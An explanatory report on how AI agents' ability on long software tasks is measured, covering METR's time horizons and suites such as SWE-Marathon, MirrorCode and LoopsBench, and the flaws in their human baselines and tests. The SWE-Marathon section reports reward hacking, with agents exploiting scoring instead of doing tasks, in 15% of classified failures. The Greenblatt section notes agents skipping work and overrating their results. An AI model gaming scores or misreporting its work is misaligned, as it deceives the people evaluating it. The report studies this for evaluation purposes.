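### Uncertain human times

Many of the longer tasks have no measured human time. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) counts 96 HCAST and RE-Bench tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 whose length comes from human attempts. The two collections contribute 162 tasks, so about two-fifths of them have only an estimated length. Among tasks of eight hours or more, which matter most for current models, 26 out of 31 have only an estimated length.

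METR checked the accuracy of measured task lengths by comparing people who had completed the same task, and the accuracy of estimated lengths by comparing them with later measurements. About 80% of single attempts were within a factor of three of the task's true length, as far as METR could determine it, and 80% of estimates were within a factor of four. A task estimated at 16 hours could plausibly take a person between 4 and 64 hours. abstractapplic distrusted the estimates for his own task because METR's data gave 18 hours for the easy version and 10 hours for the hard one.

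Random errors of this size probably make the longest tasks look longer than they are, because the highest estimates in a noisy list are disproportionately ones that were too high. When METR capped every task at eight hours, recent models' 50% horizons fell by 10 to 15%. METR also added artificial noise to the human times, measured how much the horizons grew, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This gave Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes. The method is rough, and METR couldn't rule out a true correction anywhere from zero to 60% for leading models.

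Some errors go the other way. METR drops failed attempts, and the slowest people presumably never finish, so their times don't count. In abstractapplic's example, a task that takes people one to 10 hours and one that takes them one to 100 hours would have about the same measured time.

Random uncertainty in the human times widens the confidence intervals by only 14%. An error that affects every task in the same way would matter more. ErnestScribbler considered what would happen if METR's times were all too long or all too short by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's. The horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 16-hour horizon would become 7 or 37 hours.

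Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, questions METR's human baselines. METR recruited the HCAST baseliners mainly through its employees' professional contacts, and the original horizons used about three successful attempts per task. Witkin argues that no one can generalise from so few people, recruited this way, to software engineers as a whole. He also objects that METR paid them by the hour, which rewards slowness.

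Witkin's objection is partly right, but the pay scheme also gave some people a reason to hurry. Baseliners earned $50 to $100 an hour, plus a bonus for success worth half their hourly rate times the average time people spent on the task. The fastest person to succeed got a further bonus worth the full rate times that average. On a task that took people four hours on average, someone on $100 an hour would earn $900 for finishing first in three hours. If they weren't first, they would earn $600 for finishing in four hours and $800 for finishing in six. Only people who expected to be the fastest had a reason to hurry, since everyone else earned more by taking longer.

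METR doesn't claim that its baseliners represent all engineers. Kwa acknowledges that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster, and says that consistency mattered most. Consistency is enough for comparing a 2023 model with a 2026 model, but it can't show that a 16-hour task takes a typical professional 16 hours.

### Newcomers and insiders

Even if METR had timed its programmers perfectly, it would have measured people new to the project. Insiders work faster because they know why the code is arranged as it is and remember what broke before. Naam reports that experts could be up to ten times faster than METR's generally skilled programmers. At that speed, an insider would finish a 16-hour task in about an hour and a half.

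How much this matters depends on whom the agent would replace. For a company that would otherwise hire a freelancer, METR's times are quite a good comparison. A team deciding whether an agent can replace a long-standing member should use that person's times, which could be much shorter. The gap should narrow on longer projects, because newcomers can use later what they learn in the first days, but METR's longest tasks are too short to show this.

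A model's time horizon also depends on which tools the people it is compared with can use. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which calculates horizons from a different machine-learning benchmark, uses the time a median AI researcher would need without AI help. METR allowed people to use language models on RE-Bench. Such help should make people faster, so the same model would get a shorter horizon when compared with people who have it. By 2026, an estimate that a job takes a professional two days may already assume the use of AI tools.

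### Tidy tasks and ordinary work

Witkin's other main complaint is that METR's tasks are unrealistic, and he takes much of the evidence from METR itself. A program scores every task, which limits how open-ended the work can be. The agent doesn't have to cooperate or compete with anyone, and it rarely has to ration resources. A single mistake seldom causes the agent to fail the task, and the environment mostly stays the same unless the agent changes it.

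Kwa and colleagues turned such differences into 16 "messiness" factors and scored each task of a minute or longer on them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that the mean score was 3.2 out of 16 and that no task scored above 8. Witkin points out that no model in the original paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and he argues that METR should have made this its main result. Those models date from 2025 or earlier and had horizons under two hours, so their results are a poor guide to what Claude Mythos Preview can do. But they suggest that a horizon measured on tidy tasks will be too long for messy ones.

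METR largely accepts this. Its FAQ explains that most jobs require people to deal with others and to meet standards that no algorithm can score, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate all jobs. Kwa and colleagues found similar but noisier trends on various subsets of their tasks. METR therefore defends its estimate of the growth rate more firmly than its estimates of the horizon in hours.

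Kwa gives a reason why tests of this kind will probably keep overestimating how well models do real work. AI companies can train models on any task that a program can grade, and they train heavily on such tasks. To avoid this overestimate, METR would have to make its tasks more realistic than the companies' own training material, which is hard for a nonprofit to do.

A narrower worry is that models were trained on the test itself. Witkin could identify 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in the original suite. Eleven had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks. He argues that models may have memorised some answers and that nobody can tell how many. In Time Horizon 1.1, METR counts 28 of 157 HCAST tasks as public. When it scored models on private tasks alone, most 50% horizons changed by only 5 to 10%, some up and some down. Apart from the case of Claude Opus 4.6 and RE-Bench, memorised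 answers don't seem to explain the results.

The type of work can change the time horizon far more than memorised answers do. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the same approach outside the original suite. Horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models were poor at interpreting images.

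The time a task takes a person can be a bad guide to how hard it is for an agent. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tested agents on screen-based work and found that only 11.1% of the tasks that take a skilled person under half an hour were easy for agents, while 44.4% were hard. An agent that can't reliably find the right button will struggle even with short tasks. A single horizon in hours therefore doesn't separate the screen-based tasks agents can do from those they can't.

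Software engineering involves some of this messier work too. Lee notes that workplace tasks depend on one another and on other people, that goals shift during a project, and that colleagues may disagree at the end about whether the work is any good. METR's November update came closer to these conditions by including tasks that need judgement. In one, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, Newsroom America reports. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two that scored highest on its own index.

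### Success half the time

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, responded to the excitement about Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026. He mainly objected that a graph of 50% success doesn't measure reliable performance, and that reliability has been the central weakness of generative AI. Some commentators had worried that the model had "broken" METR's graph by solving nearly everything on it. Marcus replied that the graph still has plenty of room for improvement if METR requires 80% success, and more at 95%.

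Whether 50% reliability is good enough depends on what happens to the failures. If an engineer can check each result in ten minutes and throw away the bad ones, an agent that completes half of its two-day jobs is very valuable. If results go straight to customers, or if checking takes as long as doing the work, the same agent may be worth nothing. In METR's note on limitations, Kwa likewise writes that some tasks aren't worth automating below about 98% reliability, and that a 50% horizon doesn't mean people can delegate all shorter tasks.

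A model also tends to fail on the same tasks each time. William Fithian and Drew Nguyen measured how often all of a model's runs on a task had the same result. This happened in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if each run were an independent draw from METR's fitted curve. People who learn which tasks suit a model can therefore get much better than even odds of success.

METR's 80% horizon answers part of Marcus's objection and has grown at about the same rate as the 50% horizon, but it is a weaker measurement. METR fits both horizons from one curve with only two adjustable numbers, so a model that improves on very long tasks can end up with a shorter 80% horizon. METR found that other reasonable curves would make recent 80% horizons up to twice as long, whereas *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis by a different statistical method, concludes that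 METR's estimates are about ten times too long.

The method can't reliably measure a time horizon at 99% success. Kwa estimates that METR would need about 300 highly varied tasks at each length. That estimate is reasonable, because an agent with a true failure rate of 1% would still pass all 300 about one time in 20. The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults. If 2% of them had a broken scorer or impossible instructions, a perfect agent would score 98% at every length, and METR would give it a 99% horizon of zero.

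Faults at that level are realistic. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite in January, it removed or redefined 55 of the original 170 tasks, generally because of faults like these. Marcus is right that nobody has shown reliable performance on long tasks, but the room for improvement he sees at 95% is less useful than it sounds, since faults in METR's tasks may cause some of the remaining failures.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that METR is too strict because people fail at tasks too. It defines a model's horizon as the longest task length at which the model is more reliable than METR's baseliners. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. Comparing models with people is appealing because no employer expects 99% success from a person on every two-day task, but Kwa says that baseliners often failed for reasons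 unrelated to the task's difficulty. Their success rate therefore understates how reliable a motivated employee would be, and a model can overtake them too easily.

### The trend, the ranking and the hours

These objections weaken the estimated growth rate least. An error that multiplies every human time by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged, and ErnestScribbler's doubling times changed by less than 10%. If insiders really are ten times faster than baseliners, models will reach a given horizon measured in insiders' time about a year later than in baseliners' time, at METR's latest growth rate.

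Using data from 228 tasks and 26 AIs, Fithian and Nguyen found that difficulty barely changes between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Equal multiples of time are therefore not equal steps in ability, which makes it harder to say what the time-horizon trend measures. On task families left out of the fit, their statistical models were more accurate than a strengthened version of METR's on all 12 measures. For AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, some of the new estimates are outside METR's 95% intervals.

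They don't dispute the exponential growth, and one of their results unexpectedly supports METR. When they estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time, the rescaled estimates were almost identical to METR's published horizons. METR's chart therefore seems to show accurately how quickly models are improving at this kind of task, though the hours and minutes on its axis seem only partly right. No one knows whether difficulty keeps rising at the same rate for tasks longer than 30 hours. If the relationship flattens again, moving from a one-week horizon to a one-month horizon could be easy, but if it steepens, that could take years.

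An error that changes with task length could still distort the trend. If METR's better engineers tended to take the harder tasks, the times for those tasks are too short and progress is faster than the chart suggests. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this and asked METR for the data. Kwa mentions Tom Cunningham's related concern that most of the longer tasks have only estimated times, so a consistent error in those estimates could make METR misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025. Kwa thinks the long-run doubling time is reliable because the tasks vary so widely in length. This argument is much weaker for the fast trend since 2024, which depends on the longer tasks.

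METR also points to similar exponential trends in other domains. Witkin replied, in a comment at Transformer, which published his article, that many of those benchmarks also have guessed human times and unrealistic tasks, and that AI companies train their models hard for all of them. *WeirdML Time Horizons* acknowledges that it has no ground truth and relies on the judgement of language models. The agreement between benchmarks is therefore weaker evidence than their number suggests. Still, shared faults alone seem unlikely to produce years of steady exponential growth, and companies that train for checkable tasks do get models that are better at them.

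The past trend is much more certain than any extrapolation from it. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four reasonable growth curves to the Time Horizon 1.1 data. The curves matched the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts. Marcus compares the enthusiasts to someone who sees a baby double its weight in four months and expects it to keep doubling until it leaves for college. This is a fair warning against projecting the trend for a decade, but it gives no reason to expect growth to stop in the next year rather than the next five.

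The time horizon ranks models reliably when the gaps between them are large. A model with a horizon of several hours is clearly better at these tasks than one with a horizon of several minutes. Many errors affect all models alike, so comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than their separate confidence intervals suggest. But Kwa says it makes little sense to care whether a new model is just below the previous best or 10 or 20% above it. Even the apparent doubling of the horizon from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6 falls to a factor of perhaps 1.5 on private tasks.

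METR's results for Claude Mythos Preview support the narrow claim that the model would succeed about four times out of five on self-contained software tasks that take a newcomer about four hours and that a program can check. The absolute hours don't accurately describe professional work. If an insider is ten times faster than a newcomer, they would finish the same tasks in about 25 minutes.

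## Test projects that take days or weeks

METR's suite has too few long tasks to show whether an agent can finish a project that would take a person weeks. Since late 2025, several groups have built suites almost entirely from such projects, such as writing a compiler or rebuilding a program from its documentation. They report the share of projects an agent completes instead of a time horizon. The best agents complete between none and about two-thirds of the projects, depending on the suite, and some of that variation seems to come from the suites' rules rather than the agents.

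### How to build a long task

Most of the projects come from existing software, because a finished program proves that the job is possible and defines the correct behaviour. Test designers can hide a program's source code and ask the agent to rebuild it, or ask the agent to repeat several months of work from a project's history. *LoopsBench* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses 57 university programming projects, 29 sequences of changes to open-source software, and 26 lines of research in which later papers build on the methods of earlier ones.

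Each project has a reference solution, a finished version that the agent never sees. Benchmark developers use it to test the verifier, which must pass the reference and fail an agent that does nothing. LoopsBench divides its projects into units that build on one another, so it also requires at least one of each new unit's tests to fail when only the reference code for the earlier units is in place. Otherwise an agent could get credit for a unit without doing any work on it.

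An agent that could see every test could write a program that looks up the expected answers, so most suites hide at least some tests. But engineers normally run tests as they work, and Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *SWE-Marathon* that if every test were hidden, the instructions might have to be far too specific. On most of their tasks, agents can see some tests, and stricter hidden tests decide the score.

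Under all-or-nothing scoring, a single failed test fails the whole project. One SWE-Marathon task has 31,767 checks, and all of them must pass. Code that was right 9,999 times in 10,000 would fail about three checks and get no credit. This is harsh, but a compiler that silently produces a wrong program one time in 10,000 is dangerous. Partial credit better reflects how far an agent got, but a project can score high and still lack something essential.

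The author also has to set a budget, because AI companies charge per million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. According to Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, many software benchmarks limit spending to about $1 to $10, even when the task would take a person weeks. An agent may fail under such a limit only because the money ran out.

### SWE-Marathon

Desai and colleagues released SWE-Marathon in June 2026. Its 20 tasks are eight reproductions of existing software, five clones of commercial or social products, five machine-learning projects and two optimisation problems. Each task would take a human an estimated 40 to 400 hours, or one to ten working weeks. Agents get 2 to 10 hours, depending on the task, and are not told the limit.

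One task is to build a workplace chat service like Slack. It is much like the app in Anthropic's 30-hour run, but has a published standard for what counts as finished. The agent starts in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and tools, and reads instructions that describe the required results but not how to achieve them. Three servers must run at the same time and share their data. Messages in each channel need consecutive numbers, even when people post through different servers at the same moment. If one server crashes, the other two must keep working. The servers can pass messages through Redis, a fast data store, but if Redis stops, messages must still reach the other servers within five seconds. People must also be able to join through IRC, an older chat system.

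The agent then works alone, writing code, running it and testing it. Only the final state of the container counts. The verifier makes 129 checks of the interface that other programs use, 11 of the IRC connection and three of what happens after a crash. Next, a second AI agent opens the service in a browser and tries to use it as a person would, such as by signing up, finding a channel and writing a message. A separate judge scores the evidence against a list of criteria. The final score is the lower of the two results, so a good server can't make up for an unusable page. One attempt failed because users couldn't get past the registration window, even though the server passed its tests.

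Desai and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model and scaffold, using models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and gave each one five attempts per task. None solved more than 30%. With only 20 tasks, a difference of a few percentage points between two agents is weak evidence that one is better.

The 1,300 attempts used 27.2 million tokens each on average, but the median was only 7.6 million, because a few attempts used far more, up to 877 million. The models wrote only about 0.5% of these tokens. Most of the rest were instructions and earlier results that the scaffold sent to the model again at every step. GPT-5.5's median was 0.4 million tokens with one scaffold and 4.8 million with another, so token counts are a poor measure of how much work an agent did. They don't predict success well either. When Desai and colleagues ranked the attempts at each task by tokens used, the top fifth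 passed 8.3% of the time and the bottom fifth 11.3%.

GPT-5.5 also classified 526 failures from half of the tasks. In 42% the code didn't work, and in 31% the agent ran out of time. In another 8% the agent stopped too early, and 4% mainly reflected poor checking. The remaining 15% involved reward hacking, in which an agent tries to pass by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. In all but two of the 526 failures, the agent's testing had some weakness, so better testing might have exposed the fault before the agent submitted its work.

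Agents still get stuck on projects of this length. One agent made the same tool call 877 times in a row. Claude Code's success rate was 41.9% in attempts with the least repetition of this kind and 3.2% in those with the most. Repetition may cause failure, or an agent may repeat itself because it is already failing.

A single attempt can cost hundreds of dollars, and running the full suite with five attempts per task costs tens of thousands. Desai and colleagues therefore recommend the suite for occasional tests of leading models rather than for everyday development.

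### Credit for unfinished work

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, give credit for each part of a task. Their 46 tasks include repairing a robot's mapping software, reproducing experiments and playing long games, all through a text terminal. Many start from a deliberately broken project. The grader gives each subtask a score r between 0 and 1 and a weight w, and the task's score is the weighted average:

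R = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

If a task has four subtasks of equal weight, and an agent completes two, gets halfway through another and fails the last, its score is (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0) / 4, or 0.625. A task counts as solved if the score is at least 0.95. xAI's Grok 4.5 solved 13 of the 46 tasks (28.3%), the most of the 17 models tested. It got full marks on only nine tasks (19.6%).

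All-or-nothing scoring would have hidden much of the difference between the models, since ten of the 17 solved no tasks. Of the 782 attempts, 50 solved the task, 241 scored below 0.05, and 491 fell in between. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, solved none but scored 0.94 on one task and about 0.9 on three others. Partial scores like these are useful for judging whether models are improving. But R doesn't show whether the missing 6% on Kimi's best task was a few minutes' work or the hardest part of the project, which matters to someone who needs the finished product.

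The time limit was 90 minutes, and the average attempt lasted 88.9, so many agents were probably still working when they had to stop. Li and colleagues also adjusted the tasks after repeated trials with DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model, until they were hard but still possible. SWE-Marathon selected tasks for difficulty too. A score of 28% therefore partly reflects the suite's intended difficulty, and doesn't mean that agents can do 28% of all long projects.

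### Rebuilding whole programs

Several suites ask agents to recreate software that already exists. In *ProgramBench* (2026), the agent gets a working program and its documentation, but no source code or internet access, and has to write a program that behaves the same way. RepoZero asks agents to recreate Python packages in JavaScript and C code in Rust. NL2Repo gives the agent an empty folder and a written description. MirrorCode, which Epoch AI built with METR, resembles ProgramBench but gives agents much more time. LoopsBench gives the agent a long sequence of tasks that depend on one another and keeps testing the earlier ones, so that a later change can't break them unnoticed.

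*When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li et al., 2026) tested three agents on a quarter of the tasks from four of these suites, using models chosen in July 2026, including Claude Opus 5. It sampled the tasks because running all of LoopsBench once can cost $11,354, or about $101 per task. The RepoZero, NL2Repo and ProgramBench scores below come from this paper. Where no price is available, the table gives average tokens per attempt.

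| Suite | Tasks | Measure of length | Best score | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | 40 to 400 hours of human time, estimated | Under 30% | Up to hundreds of dollars per attempt |
| Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench | 46 | 89 minutes of running time | 28.3%, or 19.6% with full marks | About $3.60 to $26 per task |
| MirrorCode | 25 programs | Up to months of human time, estimated | 56% at launch | $251 and $2,600 for two large projects |
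| ProgramBench | 200 | 12 days of project history | 0% of 50 sampled tasks | 6 to 27 million tokens |
| NL2Repo | 104 | 3.4 years of project history | 65.4% of 26 sampled tasks | 2 to 9 million tokens |
| RepoZero | 600 | 22 days of project history | 42.7% of 150 sampled tasks | 1 to 4 million tokens |
| LoopsBench | 112 | 6.6 months of project history | 25% | Up to $11,354 for the whole suite |

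Newer models may already have beaten these scores, and results on NL2Repo suggest this can happen within months. When NL2Repo came out in December 2025, no agent completed more than five of its 104 projects. About seven months later, the best agent in the table completed 17 of the 26 projects in the sample.

The length of a project's history is a bad measure of how long a task takes. For LoopsBench's research tasks, it is the time between the first paper and the last, regardless of how much anyone worked on the code in between. NL2Repo has by far the longest history in the table, but agents averaged less than 40 minutes per task and completed many of the tasks. Estimates of how long the work would take a human are more relevant, but they can be very uncertain.

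In MirrorCode's best-known result, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and over 40 commands, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes that a person without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks, or 80 to 680 hours at 40 hours a week. The best versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, so gotree doesn't count as solved under MirrorCode, which requires every test to pass. The fault was in a rarely used command for editing dates, so it seems fair to call the project nearly complete.

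MirrorCode and ProgramBench set similar tasks, but the best score is 56% on MirrorCode and zero on ProgramBench. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 scored the 56% and that every model failed on the most complex programs. The programs and tests differ, but the budgets probably matter too. For the current MirrorCode leaderboard, Epoch AI allows seven days and 10 billion tokens per attempt, and agents can run some of the tests at any time. One earlier run lasted 19 days without human help and cost $2,600. The agents in *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* had 40 minutes for a ProgramBench task. Two of the three used almost all of that time on average and passed under 2% of the tests. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, finished sooner and passed over half of the tests, but it also completed no program.

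Agents can also use a short time limit badly. Kimi Code had 40 minutes to rebuild seqtk, a program for processing genetic sequences. After 17.5 minutes, it divided 22 commands among 20 more agents, assuming they had two hours, and waited for all of them to finish. When time ran out, 18 of the agents were still working and nobody had tested the combined program. It passed 92 of 440 tests.

Cost limits how much anyone can learn from these suites. In the same study, two agents scored 25% on LoopsBench, which was seven of 28 tasks. If those tasks are a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 43%. The figure is more credible because Li, Fang and colleagues also got 25% for their best agent on all 112 tasks. That agent used Claude Opus 4.7 and had an outer loop that told it to continue after it stopped. Without the loop, it solved 17%.

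Memorisation is another concern, since models have probably seen the source code of many open-source programs in training. Epoch AI found that agents rebuilt some programs with no sign of memorisation and failed on others they seemed to have partly memorised. Memorisation therefore can't explain all the results, though Epoch AI accepts that it may have helped.

Models have improved quickly on MirrorCode. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that Epoch AI and METR estimate the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%. But MirrorCode hasn't solved METR's shortage of long tasks. In a discussion of the LessWrong post *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, a commenter writing for METR said MirrorCode had turned out to be less representative of the tasks in METR's existing suite. Adding 25 program rebuilds would make METR's long tasks mostly a measure of one unusual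 skill.

### Projects that agents can check themselves

Ryan Greenblatt's experiments for Redwood Research help explain why rebuilding software suits agents so well. An agent can write its own tests, run them, fix what fails and repeat this for days. Later tests will often expose its bad decisions. Several agents can write tests separately, so one agent's misunderstanding is less likely to spoil the whole project. AI companies can also easily train their models on this kind of work.

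Greenblatt thinks the agent's ability to check its work during the project matters more than the training. He expects a large drop in performance on tasks that a company can score but the agent can't easily check, and a smaller further drop on tasks that are hard for anyone to check.

His evidence includes the two very large software projects on which he estimated that agents did 3 to 12 months of useful work. In one, the agents came close to matching or beating a large commercial program in some respects, but their version had bugs and lacked some features. The other seemed likely to end up impressive but mostly worse than the best open-source alternative. Changing the prompts and the scaffold's settings made surprisingly little difference. He hasn't named either project, so nobody else can check his estimate, and two projects are too few to establish a success rate. Still, the gotree and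 Bun results make his estimate more believable.

Greenblatt's results are compatible with those of SWE-Marathon, where agents fail more than 70% of the time on tasks that are also largely checkable. Greenblatt counted useful progress, while SWE-Marathon requires a finished product that passes every hidden test within ten hours at most, so an agent can do months' worth of useful work and still fail. He also reminded the agents to keep going, whereas a SWE-Marathon run ends when the agent stops, and Desai and colleagues found weak testing in nearly every failure they classified.

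The agents did much worse when progress depended on good ideas. Greenblatt asked them to improve a piece of AI research that people had already optimised well. He estimates that their progress would have taken a strong professional between a few days and just over a week. They were bad at finding and choosing ideas, and spent most of their time on small adjustments.

Greenblatt had mixed results with small safety-research projects. Claude Opus 4.5 often skipped large parts of the work. Better instructions and a better scaffold reduced that problem, and the main remaining obstacle was poor judgement. The agents made weak choices or thought a result was good when it wasn't. They could still do straightforward pieces that would take a person between a day and a few weeks. He also expects agents to struggle with software that is hard to build in small steps, such as systems in which many computers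 have to coordinate.

### Does length itself make a project harder?

An agent with an 80% chance of making each of four repairs will complete all four only about 41% of the time (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41), if the repairs don't affect one another. A low score on a long task may therefore mean only that the agent had more chances to fail. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, July 2026) proposed a way to test whether a long task measures anything more than the short tasks it contains.

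A researcher would first divide the project into stages, each with its own tests. The agent would attempt each stage separately, with correct work from the earlier stages already in place. Multiplying the success rates gives the expected success rate for the whole project. The researcher would then run the same agent on the project from start to finish and compare the two rates:

Γ = ln(expected success rate / observed success rate)

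Peng and colleagues call Γ the horizon residual. If the agent in the example made all four repairs only 10% of the time, Γ would be ln(0.41 / 0.10), or about 1.4, because it succeeded about a quarter as often as expected. Γ is zero when the agent does as well on the whole project as its results on the separate stages predict. It is negative when the agent does better than predicted, perhaps because it can go back and correct its mistakes.

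Peng and colleagues propose the procedure but haven't measured a residual. None of the nine earlier studies they compared had carried out the whole procedure, but two suggest that length itself adds difficulty. In ChainSWE, which has 304 software faults arranged in 100 sequences, agents fixed 58.9% of the faults when the earlier repairs were correct, but only 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. Almost half of their later failures (318 of 663) were on faults that the same agents could fix from a correct starting point. In SWE-Milestone, agents scored about 80% or more on separate stages of a project, while the best score for continuous work was 38%.

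ChainSWE is particularly good evidence because it compares the same repairs from different starting points. The agents' own changes made the later repairs harder, not any greater difficulty in the repairs themselves.

METR's results appear to point the other way. The fitted curve for Claude Opus 4.5 gives a 71% success rate on one-hour tasks. If an eight-hour task were eight independent one-hour tasks, the model would succeed about 6% of the time, but the curve gives 43%. This isn't a fair test of the residual, because METR's eight-hour tasks don't consist of its one-hour tasks. The 71% average also combines tasks the model nearly always completes with tasks it nearly always fails. Peng and colleagues warn about this and recommend multiplying success rates within each project before averaging across projects.

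The ability to correct mistakes can matter more than either effect. An agent with a 95% chance of completing each of 100 stages would finish the project only 0.6% of the time. If tests caught every failure and the agent had one more independent attempt at each stage, it would finish 78% of the time. In practice, second attempts aren't independent, because agents tend to fail repeatedly at the same things, but even imperfect tests would help a great deal. This is why Greenblatt thinks that on easily checked work, each doubling of the time horizon may eventually become easier than the last. In LoopsBench and ChainSWE, by contrast, the agents' own tests didn't adequately protect the work that they damaged or had to build on.

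The residual would be difficult to measure because different researchers might divide the same project into different stages and get different answers. Starting an agent at the right stage can also reveal where the problem is, which makes the work easier than in the full project. Peng and colleagues accept that their proposal would be much weaker if reasonable choices kept giving residuals with opposite signs. A positive residual also wouldn't explain what went wrong. On SWE-Marathon, one scaffold summarised the agent's earlier work in 71 attempts, and none of them succeeded, compared with 8.9% of the others. The summaries may have lost important details, or the scaffold may have produced them mostly in attempts that were already going badly.

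### The price of a complete specification

MirrorCode can score a project easily because its agents have to copy a program that already works. They can run the original with any input and see what it does, which answers almost every question about what the new program should do. The verifier runs the new program on the test inputs and checks whether its output matches the original's exactly.

Real projects rarely start with such a complete specification. When Li, Fang and colleagues turned real projects into LoopsBench tasks, they found that the titles of software changes, course handouts and research papers usually left out some of what the tests would check. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to write fuller instructions based on the finished code. The agents therefore received details that the people who first did the work may have had to decide for themselves.

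Scoring vaguer work costs more and requires judgement. SWE-Marathon uses an agent with a browser in scoring four of its 20 tasks, because ordinary tests can't measure whether people would find a product usable. Greenblatt thinks most AI research isn't easy to check either, because it needs either expensive experiments or good judgement about which ideas to try and what the results mean. Writing a faster version of a precisely described experiment is easy to check, as is building simple internal tools.

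LoopsBench also leaves out projects whose developers deliberately replace earlier requirements as they explore a new design. Its tests require whatever worked at one stage to keep working, but a team that learns what its users want may have good reason to discard some of that work.

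## Who decides whether the work succeeded

A coding agent's success rate depends on who or what judges its work. Automatic tests run the code and compare what it does with what whoever wrote them expected. Expert reviewers read the code and decide whether they would accept it. People can also use the software for weeks or months to find out whether it breaks and whether other engineers can change it.

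The same work can pass one evaluation and fail another. Suppose a shop's search page is slow, and an agent speeds it up by storing the results of common searches. The tests pass because they check only that each search quickly returns the right products. A reviewer might reject the change because the code never updates the stored results. If the reviewer misses this, customers will eventually see sold-out products listed as available.

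Most published scores for coding agents come from automatic tests, mainly because tests take much less effort than expert review. METR makes about 1,000 runs to measure one model, and few experts would read that much code for every new release. Waiting to see how the code holds up in later use is even less practical, since the AI company may have replaced the model by then.

### Tests that reject good work

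SWE-bench Verified, long one of the most widely quoted tests of coding agents, has 500 problems from 12 open-source projects. For each problem, the agent gets an issue (a report of a fault or a request for a change) and the code from before anyone addressed the issue. It then writes a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. The patch counts as working if it passes hidden tests. "Verified" means that people screened the problems beforehand to remove tests that would reject valid patches.

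They missed many. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the problems, which The Decoder covered in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. At least 59.4% of the 138 had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. This can easily happen when someone writes a test with one particular solution in mind. For example, if the task is to show an error message when a file is missing, the test might check for the exact words the original developer chose. An agent that words the message differently then fails, even though its solution is correct.

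The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which were ones that models often failed, where bad tests are most likely to turn up. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. An agent that solved every problem correctly but never guessed what the flawed tests required would score about 84%.

OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. This makes the flawed tests more harmful, because a model that has memorized the original patch can reproduce its details and pass a test that an equally good independent solution would fail. Among high-scoring models, a higher score may therefore reflect memorization rather than greater engineering skill.

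OpenAI concluded that SWE-bench Verified was no longer a useful measure of coding ability and recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro. It then audited SWE-bench Pro and found that about 30% of the 731 tasks (roughly 220) were broken. If all of the broken tasks rejected correct work, a perfect agent would score only about 70%. Epoch AI rated SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" in September 2026.

OpenAI sells models that score lower when tests are too strict, so it has a reason to look for such tests. But METR, which sells no models, had to change or drop about a third of its own original tasks. Error rates of this size seem normal when people write tests for other people's code.

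Benchmark developers can catch some of the faults before release. For SWE-Marathon, the suite of 20 very long projects, Desai and colleagues required the instructions and the verifier to set the same standard for acceptable results. They typically ran three trials of each candidate task with strong agents and read the logs to separate the agent's failures from unclear instructions, broken environments and unreliable tests. This is expensive. They cite an estimate that testing takes more than half of industrial software budgets.

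### Tests that accept bad work

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) looked for the opposite error. A PR, or pull request, is a patch submitted to a project, and the maintainers who look after the project decide whether to merge it into main, the official version. METR recruited four active maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 patches for 95 issues, written by five models ranging from an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

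METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written a patch. It asked them to review as they normally would, with two exceptions. They couldn't run the project's usual automatic checks because the code was an old version, so METR told them the patches had passed tests. They also had to ignore whether a patch added new tests, which favoured the agents because projects normally expect them.

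The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches written by people, which the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. Reviewers' judgments are therefore noisy too, and a raw acceptance rate would make the agents look worse than they are. METR corrected for this by dividing the agents' rates by 68%. If maintainers accepted patches for 34% of the issues a model attempted, its adjusted score would be 34/68, or 50%.

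After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were on average 24 percentage points below the automatic ones, with a standard error of 2.7 points. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

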